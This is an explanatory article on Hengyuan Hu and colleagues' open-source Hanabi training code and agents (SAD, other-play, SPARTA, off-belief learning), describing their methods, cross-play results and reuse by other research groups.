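# Hengyuan Hu's open-source Hanabi code and its use in coordination research

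## What did Hengyuan Hu and his colleagues release?

Between 2019 and 2022, a group at Facebook AI Research (now part of Meta AI) put online its training code and trained agents for Hanabi, Antoine Bauza's cooperative card game for two to five players. Players can see each other's cards but not their own, and they share what they see through a limited number of hints. AI researchers have used the game since 2019 to study whether agents can learn to cooperate.

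Hengyuan Hu, a research engineer in that group, was first author of four of the five papers behind the code. Jakob Foerster co-wrote all five. Adam Lerer worked on four and was first author of one. Noam Brown, Alexander Peysakhovich, Brandon Cui, Luis Pineda and David Wu each worked on at least one. Hu later left the group, and *Off-Team Learning*, a 2022 follow-up by Cui, Hu and colleagues, lists Stanford University as Hu's affiliation.

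### The game and its vocabulary

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards, and the team starts with eight hint tokens and three life tokens.

On each turn a player can spend a hint token to name one colour or rank and point out every matching card in the partner's hand. A player can also discard a card, which wins back a token, or play a card, with or without knowing what it is. If the card is the next one its colour needs, counting up from 1, the team scores a point, up to a maximum of 25. A successful 5 also wins back a hint token. If the card is wrong, the team loses it and one of its three lives. Losing all three ends the game with a score of zero. Otherwise play continues until the deck runs out and each player has had one last turn.

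Good Hanabi teams get more out of a hint than its literal content. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of one player telling another that a certain card is green. The rules guarantee only that the card is that colour. But if the two have agreed to name a colour only when the card is safe to play, "green" also means "play it". An agreement like this is a convention, a meaning that players attach to an action beyond what the rules give it. Many conventions are arbitrary. Another pair could use colours to mark cards worth keeping, and players from the two pairs would misread each other badly if they played together.

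This matters because most agents learn through self-play, training with copies of themselves. Researchers usually test them with copies too, so the partners share whatever conventions training produced. Cross-play tests an agent with partners it did not train with, which in this literature usually means agents from separate training runs of the same method. Scores can be much lower in cross-play. Bellemare reported in *A Cooperative Benchmark* that a team from DeepMind and Google Brain took ten self-play agents, each scoring about 23 points with its own copy, and shuffled them into new pairs. The new pairs averaged two or three points, less than the 5.1 scored by a hand-written strategy that gives hints at random.

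Zero-shot coordination is the problem of designing a training method so that agents trained separately with it play well together the first time they meet. Ad hoc teamwork means playing well with any unfamiliar partner, including people and hand-written programs. A method can solve zero-shot coordination and still do poorly at ad hoc teamwork, because agents trained the same way may share habits that unfamiliar partners lack.

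### The platform underneath

Bellemare's post announced the Hanabi Learning Environment, the software Hu's group built its training code on. Bard, Foerster, Chandar and twelve co-authors (2019) introduced it in the paper that proposed Hanabi as a challenge for AI research. Foerster worked on both the environment and the later agents. The environment runs the game and turns each player's view of the table into numbers that a neural network can process. It also came with a learning agent, which according to Bellemare could reach about 15 points after about 16 hours on a single graphics processor (GPU).

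According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, Google DeepMind's repository for the environment dates from January 2019 and has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The repository is now archived, so people can still copy the code, but its owners no longer maintain it.

### The repositories

Hu's group published its first two repositories at the end of 2019. *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Foerster, 2020) refers readers to one of them, hanabi_SAD, for all of its code and trained agents. The Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) is a training method that shows each agent both the move its partner made and the move its partner rated best.

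In September 2020 the developers reworked the training system and added an auxiliary prediction task and other-play, a form of self-play in which each player sees the card colours relabelled at random. A copy of the README, *Other-Play & Simplified Action Decoder in Hanabi*, in a GitHub fork by the user Aeterrno-Amora documents the update. Before it, users had to build PyTorch, the neural-network library, from source, and the program could hang on some machines. In the updated code, users can train agents with different combinations of the methods by setting command-line options that turn on SAD, set the weight of the auxiliary task and shuffle the colours. One script downloads the checkpoints (the saved weights of trained agents) behind the published results, and another tests them.

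The README points to a separate licence file but does not name the licence. The repository's current status is unclear. The installation commands fetch the code from a Facebook repository called "hanabi". In June 2026 OpenTrain, a site that automatically generates assessments of research code, labelled that repository "maintained", but it gave no date for the last change and rated its confidence in the match as low. Outsiders got the code working. For example, Chandar Lab's *Lifelong Hanabi* builds on it and uses the same versions of Python, PyTorch and CUDA (Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs).

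Facebook AI (2019) announced the second repository, Hanabi_SPARTA, on 6 December 2019. SPARTA takes a finished strategy, which the developers call a blueprint, and improves on its choices during play, without any training. It tracks the exact probabilities of the hidden hands and simulates how the game might continue after each possible move. The blueprint can be a SAD agent or one of the hand-written bots that the group took from Arthur O'Dwyer's earlier Hanabi project. A script downloads the SAD checkpoints, and the hand-written bots need no GPU.

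The repository also contains a web server that lets a person play live games with the agents. Ecosyste.ms' *Cooperative Search in Hanabi (SPARTA)* reproduces the README, whose sample commands run 1,000 games for a plain agent, ten when one player searches, and one when both do. These numbers give a rough idea of how much computation search takes.

Ecosyste.ms lists SPARTA's licence as MIT, which allows commercial use, but the README on the same page lists it as CC-by-NC, which does not. GitHub normally determines the licence it displays from the licence file, and the README refers to that same file, so MIT is probably current and the README line out of date. Anyone planning commercial use can confirm this in the licence file.

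The third repository, off-belief-learning, followed more slowly. Off-belief learning (OBL) trains agents to interpret past moves as if a fixed earlier policy had made them. In the 2021 paper, Hu and colleagues promised to open-source their code and all their models. The code was online by 25 January 2022, when Sokrates' *Components & Dependencies* (2022), an automated analysis, counted 99 files and 13,321 lines. Nearly two-fifths of those lines belong to a bundled copy of the Hanabi Learning Environment. Meta AI's *Teaching AI to be more collaborative with humans* (2022) publicised the release that April, along with a demo in which anyone could play with an OBL agent. The last change to the repository came four months later. OpenTrain advises users to make their own copy and expect several days of work before they can reproduce anything.

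| Repository | Software | Licence | Last known change | Status | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanabi Learning Environment | Python | Apache 2.0 | February 2023 | Archived | Ecosyste.ms |
| hanabi_SAD | Python 3.7, PyTorch 1.5.1, CUDA 10.1, cuDNN 7.6.5 | In a licence file; README does not name it | September 2020 (major update) | Unconfirmed | GitHub |
| Hanabi_SPARTA | Python 3, PyTorch 1.2 or later, Boost 1.69 or later; CUDA for SAD agents | MIT or CC-by-NC | July 2023 | Archived | Ecosyste.ms |
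| off-belief-learning | PyTorch, version unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | August 2022 | Archived | OpenTrain |

A fourth piece of work, learned belief search (LBS), may never have been fully released. LBS is a search method related to SPARTA that needs less computation, because it samples the hidden cards from a trained model instead of listing every possibility. *Learned Belief Search* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) ends with a plan to open-source all of the code but gives no address, and no public repository for it is known. Part of the code may have been released with OBL. OBL training needs a model that guesses hidden cards, and the group trained that model with the procedure from the LBS paper, so a complete OBL release would have to include that step. No release of the search program itself has been confirmed.

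### The training system

All of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, which means they play and adjust towards whatever earned points. This takes a huge number of games. The DeepMind and Google Brain team had trained its strongest agent on 20 billion moves, which Bellemare converted to 166 million hours of human play. Much of hanabi_SAD's practical value comes from running games quickly on one machine.

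The process starts with many games running in parallel. The computer's ordinary processor (CPU) handles the rules, which takes little computation. Choosing a move takes much more, because the agent's neural network has to estimate the value of every option. GPUs do this efficiently when they receive many requests at once, so each CPU thread steps through a set of games, collects the positions that need a decision, and sends them to a GPU as one batch. Players try random moves at different rates across threads, from one move in ten down to practically never, so that the games include both wild and careful play.

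When a game ends, the program stores all of it as a single training example in a replay buffer, a large memory of recent games. It stores whole games because the network carries a running summary from move to move, and this summary starts from zero at the beginning of a game. If the program stored fragments, it would also need the summary at the start of each fragment, which an older version of the network would have computed. Hu and Foerster capped games at 80 steps and kept 65,536 of them in the buffer when training two-player SAD agents.

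While the game threads play, a separate training loop on another GPU draws games from the buffer and updates the network, and neither has to wait for the other. The loop samples games more often if the network predicted them badly, and the single worst prediction in a game counts for most of that game's priority. After every ten updates, the loop sends a new copy of the network to the game threads.

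Hu and Foerster ran 6,400 games at a time, with 80 games in each of 80 threads, on one machine with 40 CPU cores and two GPUs. Earlier systems ran one game per thread and also did the network's calculations on the CPU. Hu and Foerster estimated that running 6,400 games that way would have taken at least a few hundred cores, spread over several machines. A university group can get a single server with two GPUs far more easily than time on a cluster, and it doesn't have to make many machines work together.

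Later versions needed somewhat more hardware. The updated hanabi_SAD uses two GPUs for debugging and three for a full run. OBL uses the same 40 cores and three GPUs, plus one or two more GPUs for the model that guesses hidden cards. In that version, each thread starts its next set of games without waiting for the GPU's output. The extra speed alone raised the average two-player score of the SAD paper's plain value-decomposition baseline from 23.83 to 24.27 when Hu and colleagues reran it on the new system.

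Hu and Foerster trained 13 agents for each of four methods at each of four player counts, 208 runs in all. They mention 72 hours of training. If every run took that long, repeating the whole comparison on one such machine would take about 620 days. A small group could do a few runs itself, but it needed the downloadable checkpoints for a broad comparison.

Hu and Foerster believed that researchers badly needed a starting point for the ad hoc teamwork part of the Hanabi challenge, and that the released code and agents would provide one. SAD trains agents by self-play, so they had no experience with unfamiliar partners. They were still useful for this research because it requires a supply of such partners, and a set of strong agents with conflicting conventions is a good source. Hu and colleagues soon used the release themselves, taking the 12 SAD agents for the OBL paper from the public repository.

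## How do the released agents learn, and how well do they coordinate?

The SAD, other-play and OBL agents all use Q-learning. A neural network estimates how many more points the team will score after each legal move, and the agent normally makes the move with the highest estimate. In the simplest version, each player learns its own estimates and treats its partner as part of the environment. A value-decomposition network (VDN) instead estimates the team's future points as the sum of one value per player, so training takes both players' choices into account.

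SAD and the two search methods raise the score of partners who already know each other's strategy, while other-play and OBL are for partners who have never met.

### The Simplified Action Decoder

A Hanabi player learns about its own cards partly by working out why its partner made a move. This is harder during training, because agents have to try random moves to discover better ones, and a player can't infer anything about its cards from a partner's random move.

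Hu and Foerster derived the effect from Bayes' rule. Suppose, for example, that a player thinks 100 histories of the game are equally likely, where a history is one possible deal of the cards plus the moves so far. The partner then makes a move that would be its best choice in only one of the 100. If the partner always plays its best move, the player knows which history is real.

Now suppose the partner picks at random 10% of the time from the 20 possible moves in two-player Hanabi. The chance of seeing this move is 0.9 + 0.1/20, or 0.905, in the matching history and 0.005 in each of the other 99. The player therefore gives the matching history a probability of 0.905 / (0.905 + 99 × 0.005), or about 65%. With 1,000 histories instead of 100, the probability would be 15%.

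SAD removes this uncertainty by having the agent choose two moves on every turn. The first may be random, and the second is the move the agent rates best. The game carries out only the first, but the partner's network receives the second as an extra input on the next turn. Because the second move is never random, the belief in the example returns to 100%.

The agents can share which move they rated best only during training, when one program controls both players. After training, they stop exploring and always play the move they rate best, so each agent can use the move it sees its partner make as the extra input.

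Hu and Foerster first tried the idea in a tiny two-player game. Each player holds one of two cards, and the second player sees the first one's move before choosing. The pair can always get 8 points without communicating, or 10 if the first player's move signals its card. Ordinary Q-learning averaged about 9.5 points, and adding the extra input raised the average to 9.97.

In Hanabi, SAD's benefit over VDN was smaller and depended on the number of players. Over 13 training runs with two players, VDN averaged 23.83 and SAD 23.87. The gap was wider with five players, where VDN averaged 21.18 and SAD 22.06, but there was no real difference with three. Adding the auxiliary task (AUX), in which the agent also learns to predict whether each of its cards is playable, discardable or unknown, raised SAD's two-player average to 24.02 but lowered its averages with three, four and five players.

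### Other-play

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game of ten levers to show why self-play agents fail with unfamiliar partners. Two strangers each pull a lever and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each, and the tenth is worth 0.9.

Agents that train together settle on one of the nine levers worth a full point and get that point every time. Because nothing distinguishes these nine levers, agents from separate runs choose the same one only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. They would do much better with the 0.9 lever, which both can identify, but agents trained through self-play never pick it.

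Other-play changes the objective so that training favours choices like the 0.9 lever. Self-play looks for the two players' strategies, π¹ and π², that have the highest expected score J(π¹, π²). Other-play maximises this instead:

average over all φ of J(π¹, φ(π²))

Here φ is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, and φ(π²) is the partner's strategy translated into the new labels. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine equal levers. Always pulling the same one of the nine then earns 0.11 on average, while pulling the tenth earns 0.9.

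In Hanabi, the colours are interchangeable but the ranks are not, since a 1 has to be played before a 2. At the start of each training game, the program gives each player its own random shuffle of the five colours and translates everything that player sees and does. One player's "red" may therefore reach the other as "blue". A convention such as "red means play your second card" then usually fails, and the agents stop using it, whereas a convention based on rank, such as "play the card whose rank I name", works under any shuffle.

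Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, using four network designs and three random seeds per design. They then paired agents trained with the same method, and each pair played 10,000 games.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD + other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD + AUX | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
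| SAD + AUX + other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Self-play scores barely differ, while cross-play scores range from almost nothing to 22 points. The auxiliary task alone helped more than other-play alone, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the task encouraging agents to act on what they actually know about their cards. Among SAD + other-play agents, those with the simplest network cooperated almost perfectly, while those with more complicated networks developed different strategies.

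Colour-shuffling cannot prevent every arbitrary convention. The worst partner among the SAD + other-play agents used all colour hints to mean "play your fifth card". This rule treats every colour the same, so shuffling the colours doesn't affect it. The same would be true of a rule that all colour hints mean "play your first card". An agent using one rule would fail with a partner using the other, even though other-play allows both.

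Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) showed in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that this is a general problem. The original argument that other-play is optimal relied on only one strategy maximising its objective, but several incompatible strategies can do so. Plain other-play's gap of more than 8 points between self-play and cross-play may therefore come from the method itself, and better training might not close it. Treutlein and colleagues proved that a shared tie-breaking rule would solve the problem as they had formalised it, but concluded that their formalisation didn't capture the aim of zero-shot coordination, which is to work without arbitrary agreements.

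All 12 agents in the test also came from one codebase, whereas zero-shot coordination is meant for teams that write their own code from a shared description. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether sharing a codebase matters, using other-play in another cooperative game, Yokai. They built 22 versions of the training program that differed in details such as the network type and learning-rate schedule, and kept the 11 that produced competent agents. Pairs of agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points, and pairs from different versions averaged 4.85.

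That is good evidence for the usual test, at least with other-play. But Wolski and colleagues did not use Q-learning, which all the agents here rely on, and they left OBL for future work.

### Search during play

The two search methods improve a trained agent's choices during the game. SPARTA keeps its probabilities exact by listing every hand the searching player might hold and ruling out any that would have led the partner to move differently.

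*Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2020) proved that search cannot lower the original strategy's expected score, apart from an error that shrinks as the number of simulations grows. In two-player tests with a SAD agent, search by one player raised the score from 24.08 to 24.53 and the share of perfect games from 56% to 71%. When both players searched, these rose to 24.61 and 75.5%.

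Learned belief search (LBS) gives up some of this accuracy for speed by drawing hands from a network that predicts cards. It can also stop each simulation after a few moves and use the agent's estimate of the points still to come. Hu and colleagues found that looking 16 moves ahead gave 91% of SPARTA's improvement with 4.6 times less computation, or 47 seconds per game instead of 215. Looking one move ahead gave 55% of the improvement with 35.8 times less computation. In a variant with seven cards per hand, SPARTA ran out of memory, while LBS raised the score from 23.67 to 24.26.

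Neither method is designed for unfamiliar partners. The searching player uses its partner's strategy to interpret past moves and predict future ones, so it has to know that strategy. Even with two copies of the same agent, the score drops from 24.48 to 24.34 if both use LBS, because each player's card-guessing network is built for a partner who isn't searching.

### Off-belief learning

An OBL agent assumes that past moves came from a fixed policy, π₀, and that everyone will follow the new policy it is learning, π₁, from now on. At level 1, π₀ chooses moves at random. Random hints carry no information about a player's intentions, so the agent infers from them only what the rules guarantee. It can still learn to give useful hints, because it expects its partner to use those facts well.

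Hu and colleagues demonstrated the difference with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can turn on a light, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal, or quit and earn 1 point.

Self-play agents used the light as a code. When agents from separate runs were paired, they scored 10 if their codes happened to match and −10 if they didn't. OBL agents removed the barrier and scored 5 in every pairing. Hu and colleagues also tried cognitive hierarchies, a method whose first level expects its partner to keep playing at random. Those agents quit, because showing the animal doesn't help a partner who guesses randomly.

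The update rule has two parts:

Q(a | h) = average of [r + V₁] over hidden cards drawn from B₀(h)

π₁(a | h) is proportional to exp(Q(a | h) / T)

Here h is everything the player has seen and done, and a is a possible move. B₀(h) gives the probability of each set of hidden cards if π₀ had made all the moves so far. The immediate reward is r, and V₁ is the expected later score if everyone plays π₁. The temperature T controls how strongly the agent prefers better moves. When T is low, the agent nearly always chooses the best move.

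Hanabi has far too many situations to calculate this exactly, so the program approximates it by resampling the hidden cards:

1. It trains a card-guessing network, like the one in LBS, on games played by π₀.
2. On each turn of a new game, it draws a possible hand for the acting player from that network and puts it into a copy of the game.
3. It makes the agent's chosen move in both the real game and the copy.
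4. In the copy, the partner replies using the current version of π₁.
5. The agent learns from the points scored in the copy, plus its own estimate of the points still to come at its next turn.

The real game continues with the real cards, but the agent learns from hands that fit π₀'s behaviour, so it cannot pick up a private code from its current partner. Hu and colleagues point out that an ordinary agent given these beliefs as an extra input would still develop conventions.

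They also proved that for any starting policy and any T above zero, there is exactly one π₁. The proof works backwards from the end of the game. The last move's value depends only on the rewards and on beliefs fixed by π₀. That value determines how the agent chooses the last move, which determines the value of the move before it, and so on back to the start. Two teams that agree on π₀ and T should therefore end up with the same policy without exchanging agents.

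The theorem requires a game of limited length in which players take turns. If two players must choose the same one of two buttons at the same moment, they have no past moves to interpret, so OBL can settle on either button, as self-play can. Having the players choose in sequence, with the first choice hidden until both are done, makes the game turn-based, but the order may affect the result. The guarantee also covers only exact calculation. In the cat-and-dog game, higher OBL levels began to differ between runs because some situations came up too rarely.

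Higher levels reintroduce conventions gradually. Level 2 uses level 1 as its π₀, level 3 uses level 2, and so on. For example, a level 1 agent chooses whether to hint a card's colour or rank first based on which is more likely to give its partner a playable card. At level 2, the card-guessing network learns this order, so the agent begins to infer more from a hint than its literal content. Every run starts from the same random play, so separately trained agents tend to develop the same habits.

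Hu and colleagues compared the levels with older methods in two-player Hanabi. They tested each agent in self-play, in cross-play and with three unfamiliar partners. Rank Bot mostly hints ranks to show that a card is playable, Color Bot does the same with colours, and Clone Bot imitates human games.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Rank Bot | With Color Bot | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
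| SAD (downloaded) | 23.97 | 2.52 | 7.29 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| OBL level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| OBL level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

The downloaded SAD agents have different networks from the others, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Rank Bot is itself one of the five other-play agents, so other-play's score of 22.81 with it is little more than another cross-play score, but other-play scores only 4.05 with Color Bot.

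The Clone Bot column best shows how the agents play with unfamiliar partners. OBL level 1, which uses no conventions, scores three points less than other-play in self-play but five points more with Clone Bot. Level 4 scores another three points higher with Clone Bot. Scores with Rank Bot, however, peak at 15.99 at level 2 and then fall. With three players, level 2 is also the best partner for Clone Bot, at 14.09. OBL's cross-play advantage over other-play is larger with three players than with two, with level 4 scoring 23.02 and other-play 17.36.

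### Comparing published scores

When Hu and colleagues reran the older methods on OBL's faster training system, ten times each, SAD's advantage in self-play disappeared.

| Method | Two players, original | Two players, rerun | Three players, original | Three players, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | 23.83 | 24.27 | 23.71 | 24.32 |
| SAD | 23.87 | 24.26 | 23.69 | 24.24 |
| SAD + AUX | 24.02 | not rerun | 23.56 | not rerun |
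| VDN + AUX | not tested | 24.26 | not tested | 24.08 |

With two players, the new system raised plain VDN's score by 0.44 points, more than twice the largest gap between VDN and the SAD variants in the original test. Hu and colleagues argue that with this much training data, VDN no longer needs the extra help. The auxiliary task didn't improve self-play either, but it still improved cross-play significantly. The rerun didn't include four- or five-player games, where SAD's original lead was largest.

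If a new method scores 24.2, its lead over SAD's published average of 23.87 could easily come from faster hardware or longer training rather than from a better method. A fair comparison requires rerunning SAD on the same system with the same amount of training.

Scores can be compared only if they were calculated the same way. The 24.08 often given for SAD is the best of 13 runs with the auxiliary task, and the average was 24.02. Some researchers let a team keep its points after losing all its lives, while Hu and Foerster score such a game as zero.

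Published cross-play scores have the same problem. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, wrote their own version of OBL using a different learning algorithm, PPO. With three players, their level 4 agents scored 24.47 in cross-play, compared with 23.02 in the original OBL paper.

Forkel and colleagues also trained ordinary self-play agents with PPO, using different strengths of entropy bonus, which rewards agents for keeping their choices varied during training. Increasing the bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the two-player cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45, higher than any published OBL result. The same approach failed in Yokai, where a bonus strong enough to make separate runs agree also kept the agents from learning to play well. Forkel and colleagues recommend measuring cross-play as well as self-play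 when choosing the bonus, and trying much higher values than usual. A self-play baseline without this tuning can make a specialised coordination method look better than it is.

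## How have other researchers used the code and agents?

Hanabi papers routinely cite SAD, other-play and OBL, but a citation doesn't show that anyone ran Hu's software. Some researchers quote a published score next to their own, some copy and modify the training code, and others load the released checkpoints and play games with them, as baselines or as partners for a new agent.

A checkpoint plays the same way for everyone who runs it, so several groups can test their agents with the same partner. This avoids relying on quoted scores, which depend on the original hardware, training time and scoring rule.

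Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) quoted published scores in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* to compare language models with trained Hanabi agents. Forkel and colleagues also quoted scores, alongside results from their own version of OBL. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) trained new agents with SAD and other-play in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*. Three outside groups ran the original agents: Lucas and Allen (2022) in *Any-Play*; Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025) in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*; and Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) in *The Convention Gap*.

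| Study | Code | Original agents it ran |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas and Allen | Copy of the SAD and other-play repository | 104, including SAD, other-play and OBL |
| Sudhakar and colleagues | Copy of instruct-rl, a later repository of Hu's | Two-player other-play and OBL |
| Fukushima and colleagues | Own engine for replaying games | OBL levels 1 to 5 |
| Yu and colleagues | Source not named | None |
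| Forkel and colleagues | Own version of OBL | None |
| Ramesh and colleagues | Hanabi Learning Environment | None in the main experiments |

Hu's collaborators were among the first to reuse the work. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2021) used the SAD paper's training set-up and the OBL paper's three test partners in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*. In k-level reasoning, each agent learns the best reply to the agent one level below it, starting from a partner that moves at random. The team found that training all levels at once worked better than training them in turn, because an agent that learns with a finished partner picks up that partner's quirks. Off-team learning, the 2022 follow-up to OBL, scored 24.30 points in two-player cross-play, compared with 23.76 for level 4 of the original OBL.

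### Testing with partners from other methods

Keane Lucas of Carnegie Mellon University and Ross Allen of MIT Lincoln Laboratory wanted agents that could play with partners trained differently. Their method, Any-Play, exposes an agent to many styles of play in a single training run.

At the start of each game, one player, the specializer, receives a random number z. The other player, the accommodator, doesn't see the number and has to guess it from the way its partner plays. Both players receive the same reward:

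reward = points scored + λ log q(z | o)

Here q(z | o) is the probability that the accommodator's guessing network assigns to the correct number given the observations o, and λ sets how much the guess counts. The second term rewards the specializer for playing in a recognisably different way for each number, and the first keeps every style competent. After training, Lucas and Allen discard the specializer and test only the accommodator.

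They first tried this in the cat-and-dog game from the OBL paper. With four possible numbers, all ten agents worked perfectly together. Alice has exactly four actions, so she uses her action to announce the number and reveals nothing about the animal unless she removes the barrier. Bob then learns to guess only when he can see the animal. With two, three, five or six possible numbers, some pairs failed. The exact count mattered less in Hanabi, where several settings between 8 and 64 improved on the baselines.

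For Hanabi, Lucas and Allen copied the SAD and other-play code, kept its learning algorithm, and added the random number and the guessing network. They trained 24 agents, 12 with the auxiliary task and 12 without. The earlier researchers gave them another 104: 51 from the SAD paper, 48 from the other-play paper, and five level 5 OBL agents. Retraining these 104 agents on one machine would have taken about ten months at the 72 hours per run that Hu and Foerster mention.

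Lucas and Allen paired all 128 agents with one another for 2,500 games per pairing, or about 41 million in total. They separated cross-play between agents trained by the same method, which is the usual test, from cross-play between agents trained by different methods. They also tested SAD + AUX and the methods meant for unfamiliar partners using only partners from three ordinary self-play methods: VDN, SAD and independent Q-learning (IQL), in which each player learns its own values.

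| Method | Self-play | Within method | Across methods | With IQL, VDN and SAD only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 23.8 | 11.9 | 11.1 | – |
| VDN | 23.8 | 8.1 | 9.2 | – |
| SAD | 23.9 | 4.5 | 7.3 | – |
| SAD + AUX | 24.1 | 17.7 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| SAD + other-play | 23.9 | 15.3 | 12.2 | 5.8 |
| SAD + AUX + other-play | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
| OBL level 5 | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| SAD + Any-Play | 21.6 | 13.5 | 10.3 | 6.4 |
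| SAD + AUX + Any-Play | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 7.4 |

Any-Play with the auxiliary task scored highest across methods, but only by about one point, and it scored 1.6 points lower than SAD + AUX in self-play. OBL agents played almost perfectly with one another but badly with nearly all other agents.

OBL's low score doesn't mean that it failed at its original aim, zero-shot coordination. As Wolski and colleagues point out, zero-shot coordination assumes that the two sides have agreed on a training method, and pairing agents trained by different methods drops that assumption. Such pairings test ad hoc teamwork, which people often care about more.

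### How the choice of partners affects the score

Averaging scores over a pool of partners favours agents that play well with the majority. For example, if most partners use rank hints to mean "play this card", an agent that reads rank hints that way will seem good at cooperating in general.

In Lucas and Allen's pool, 74 of the 104 supplied agents and all 24 Any-Play agents use SAD. OBL was therefore paired with 123 partners from other methods, 98 of which use SAD, a method OBL doesn't use.

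Lucas and Allen acknowledge this and argue that building on SAD probably hurt their method. Plain SAD agents scored lower than IQL or VDN agents when paired with agents trained by other methods, even though many agents in the pool came from methods related to SAD. Their argument is reasonable for SAD itself, since SAD agents from separate runs rarely share conventions.

The auxiliary task is a more likely source of bias, because it makes separately trained agents more alike. At least 49 of the 128 agents use it, and the three SAD-based methods that include it have the three highest scores across methods. None of the partners used the task in the test with only IQL, VDN and SAD agents. Every method's score fell in that test, and SAD + AUX's lead over SAD + other-play shrank from 0.9 points to 0.1, which suggests that much of the lead came from being paired with similar agents. Any-Play kept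 its advantage, so its result doesn't depend entirely on the larger pool.

Neither pool includes hand-written bots or agents that imitate people. The OBL paper found almost the opposite ranking with Clone Bot, which imitates human games, with OBL level 4 scoring about twice as much as other-play. The Any-Play table therefore doesn't show that OBL is a poor partner for people or that Any-Play is a good one. MIT Lincoln Laboratory did not test Any-Play with human players.

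Other researchers have avoided Hu's agents. *On-the-fly Strategy Adaptation for ad-hoc Agent Coordination* (2022) uses four hand-written bots and agents trained with two other learning algorithms. It also compares games where the partner's strategy is in the adapting agent's library with games where it isn't. Studies that use public checkpoints need the same comparison, because a checkpoint is no longer an unfamiliar partner once an agent has trained with it.

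Lucas and Allen warn against comparing scores from different pools. Reporting the score with each type of partner separately would be more useful, because readers could see which partners raise or lower the average.

### Released agents as partners and teachers

Sudhakar and colleagues, most of them in Montreal, wanted one agent that could play with any number of players. Hu's networks take in a fixed-length list of numbers and produce one value per possible move, and the lengths of both lists change when a player joins. Their agent, R3D2, instead takes written descriptions of the game and of each legal move, so an extra player only adds text. For each move, a small language model converts the two descriptions into numbers, and the rest of the network combines them to estimate the move's value.

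R3D2 learns through ordinary self-play. For the two-player tests, Sudhakar and colleagues took the other-play and OBL checkpoints from the original papers and trained their own IQL baseline. They used three agents per method and played 1,000 games for each pairing. R3D2 agents from separate runs scored about as well with each other as with copies of themselves, and they worked better with OBL agents than the IQL or other-play agents did.

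To find out why, Sudhakar and colleagues trained a version that reads text but still chooses from a fixed list of moves. It did better in cross-play than the IQL baseline but worse than R3D2, so reading text and describing the moves in words both helped.

Sudhakar and colleagues also concluded that R3D2 is more flexible than OBL because it scored higher with the IQL agents. But R3D2 and the IQL baseline both learn through independent self-play, so they may have developed similar conventions. The other-play result is uncertain too. The checkpoints did worse in cross-play than in self-play, which the researchers attribute to some runs not having learned the colour symmetry properly. With only three agents, a single odd one takes part in two of the three pairings, compared with one pairing in six among the 12 agents in the original test.

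Sudhakar and colleagues compare R3D2 with OBL only in two-player games. They say this is because the original studies examined only two-player games, but the OBL paper also reports three-player scores.

They also used an OBL agent as a teacher for two small language models, BERT and DistilBERT. They recorded the agent's games, kept those that scored more than 20, and trained the models on 44,000 positions from them, with equal numbers of each possible move. The models averaged around 10 points, with a best game of 23, so copying a strong player's individual moves was not enough to play consistently well.

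### Retraining instead of downloading

Yu and colleagues, at Tsinghua University, studied why some pairs of agents cooperate better than others. They trained ten agents with each of IQL, VDN and SAD, and measured how closely an unfamiliar partner resembled the partner an agent had trained with. They had the agent play with the unfamiliar partner and calculated a similarity score, which is the share of that partner's turns on which the training partner would have made the same move.

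This score predicted the points well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.91 over 900 pairings. Thirty of these paired an agent with itself, where the similarity is perfect and the score is high, so they may have raised the correlations slightly.

Yu and colleagues then applied the finding to training. For the last 100 of 500 epochs, they replaced one in five of the partner's moves with a random alternative, so that the agent couldn't rely too heavily on one partner's habits. They compared this method with other-play by pairing separately trained agents from the same method (cross-play).

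| Base method | Unchanged | With other-play | With altered partner moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 13.55 | 11.93 | 15.72 |
| VDN | 7.70 | 6.11 | 11.38 |
| SAD | 14.12 | 11.35 | 14.70 |

Altering the partner's moves helped VDN most. SAD's gain was smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Surprisingly, other-play made all three methods worse, whereas in Hu and colleagues' test it raised SAD's score from 2.52 to 15.32.

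Hu and colleagues mixed four network designs, while Yu and colleagues varied only the random seed. That could explain why Yu's plain SAD agents worked better together, but not why other-play lowered the score. Testing the released other-play agents the same way would have helped show whether the new training runs caused the drop.

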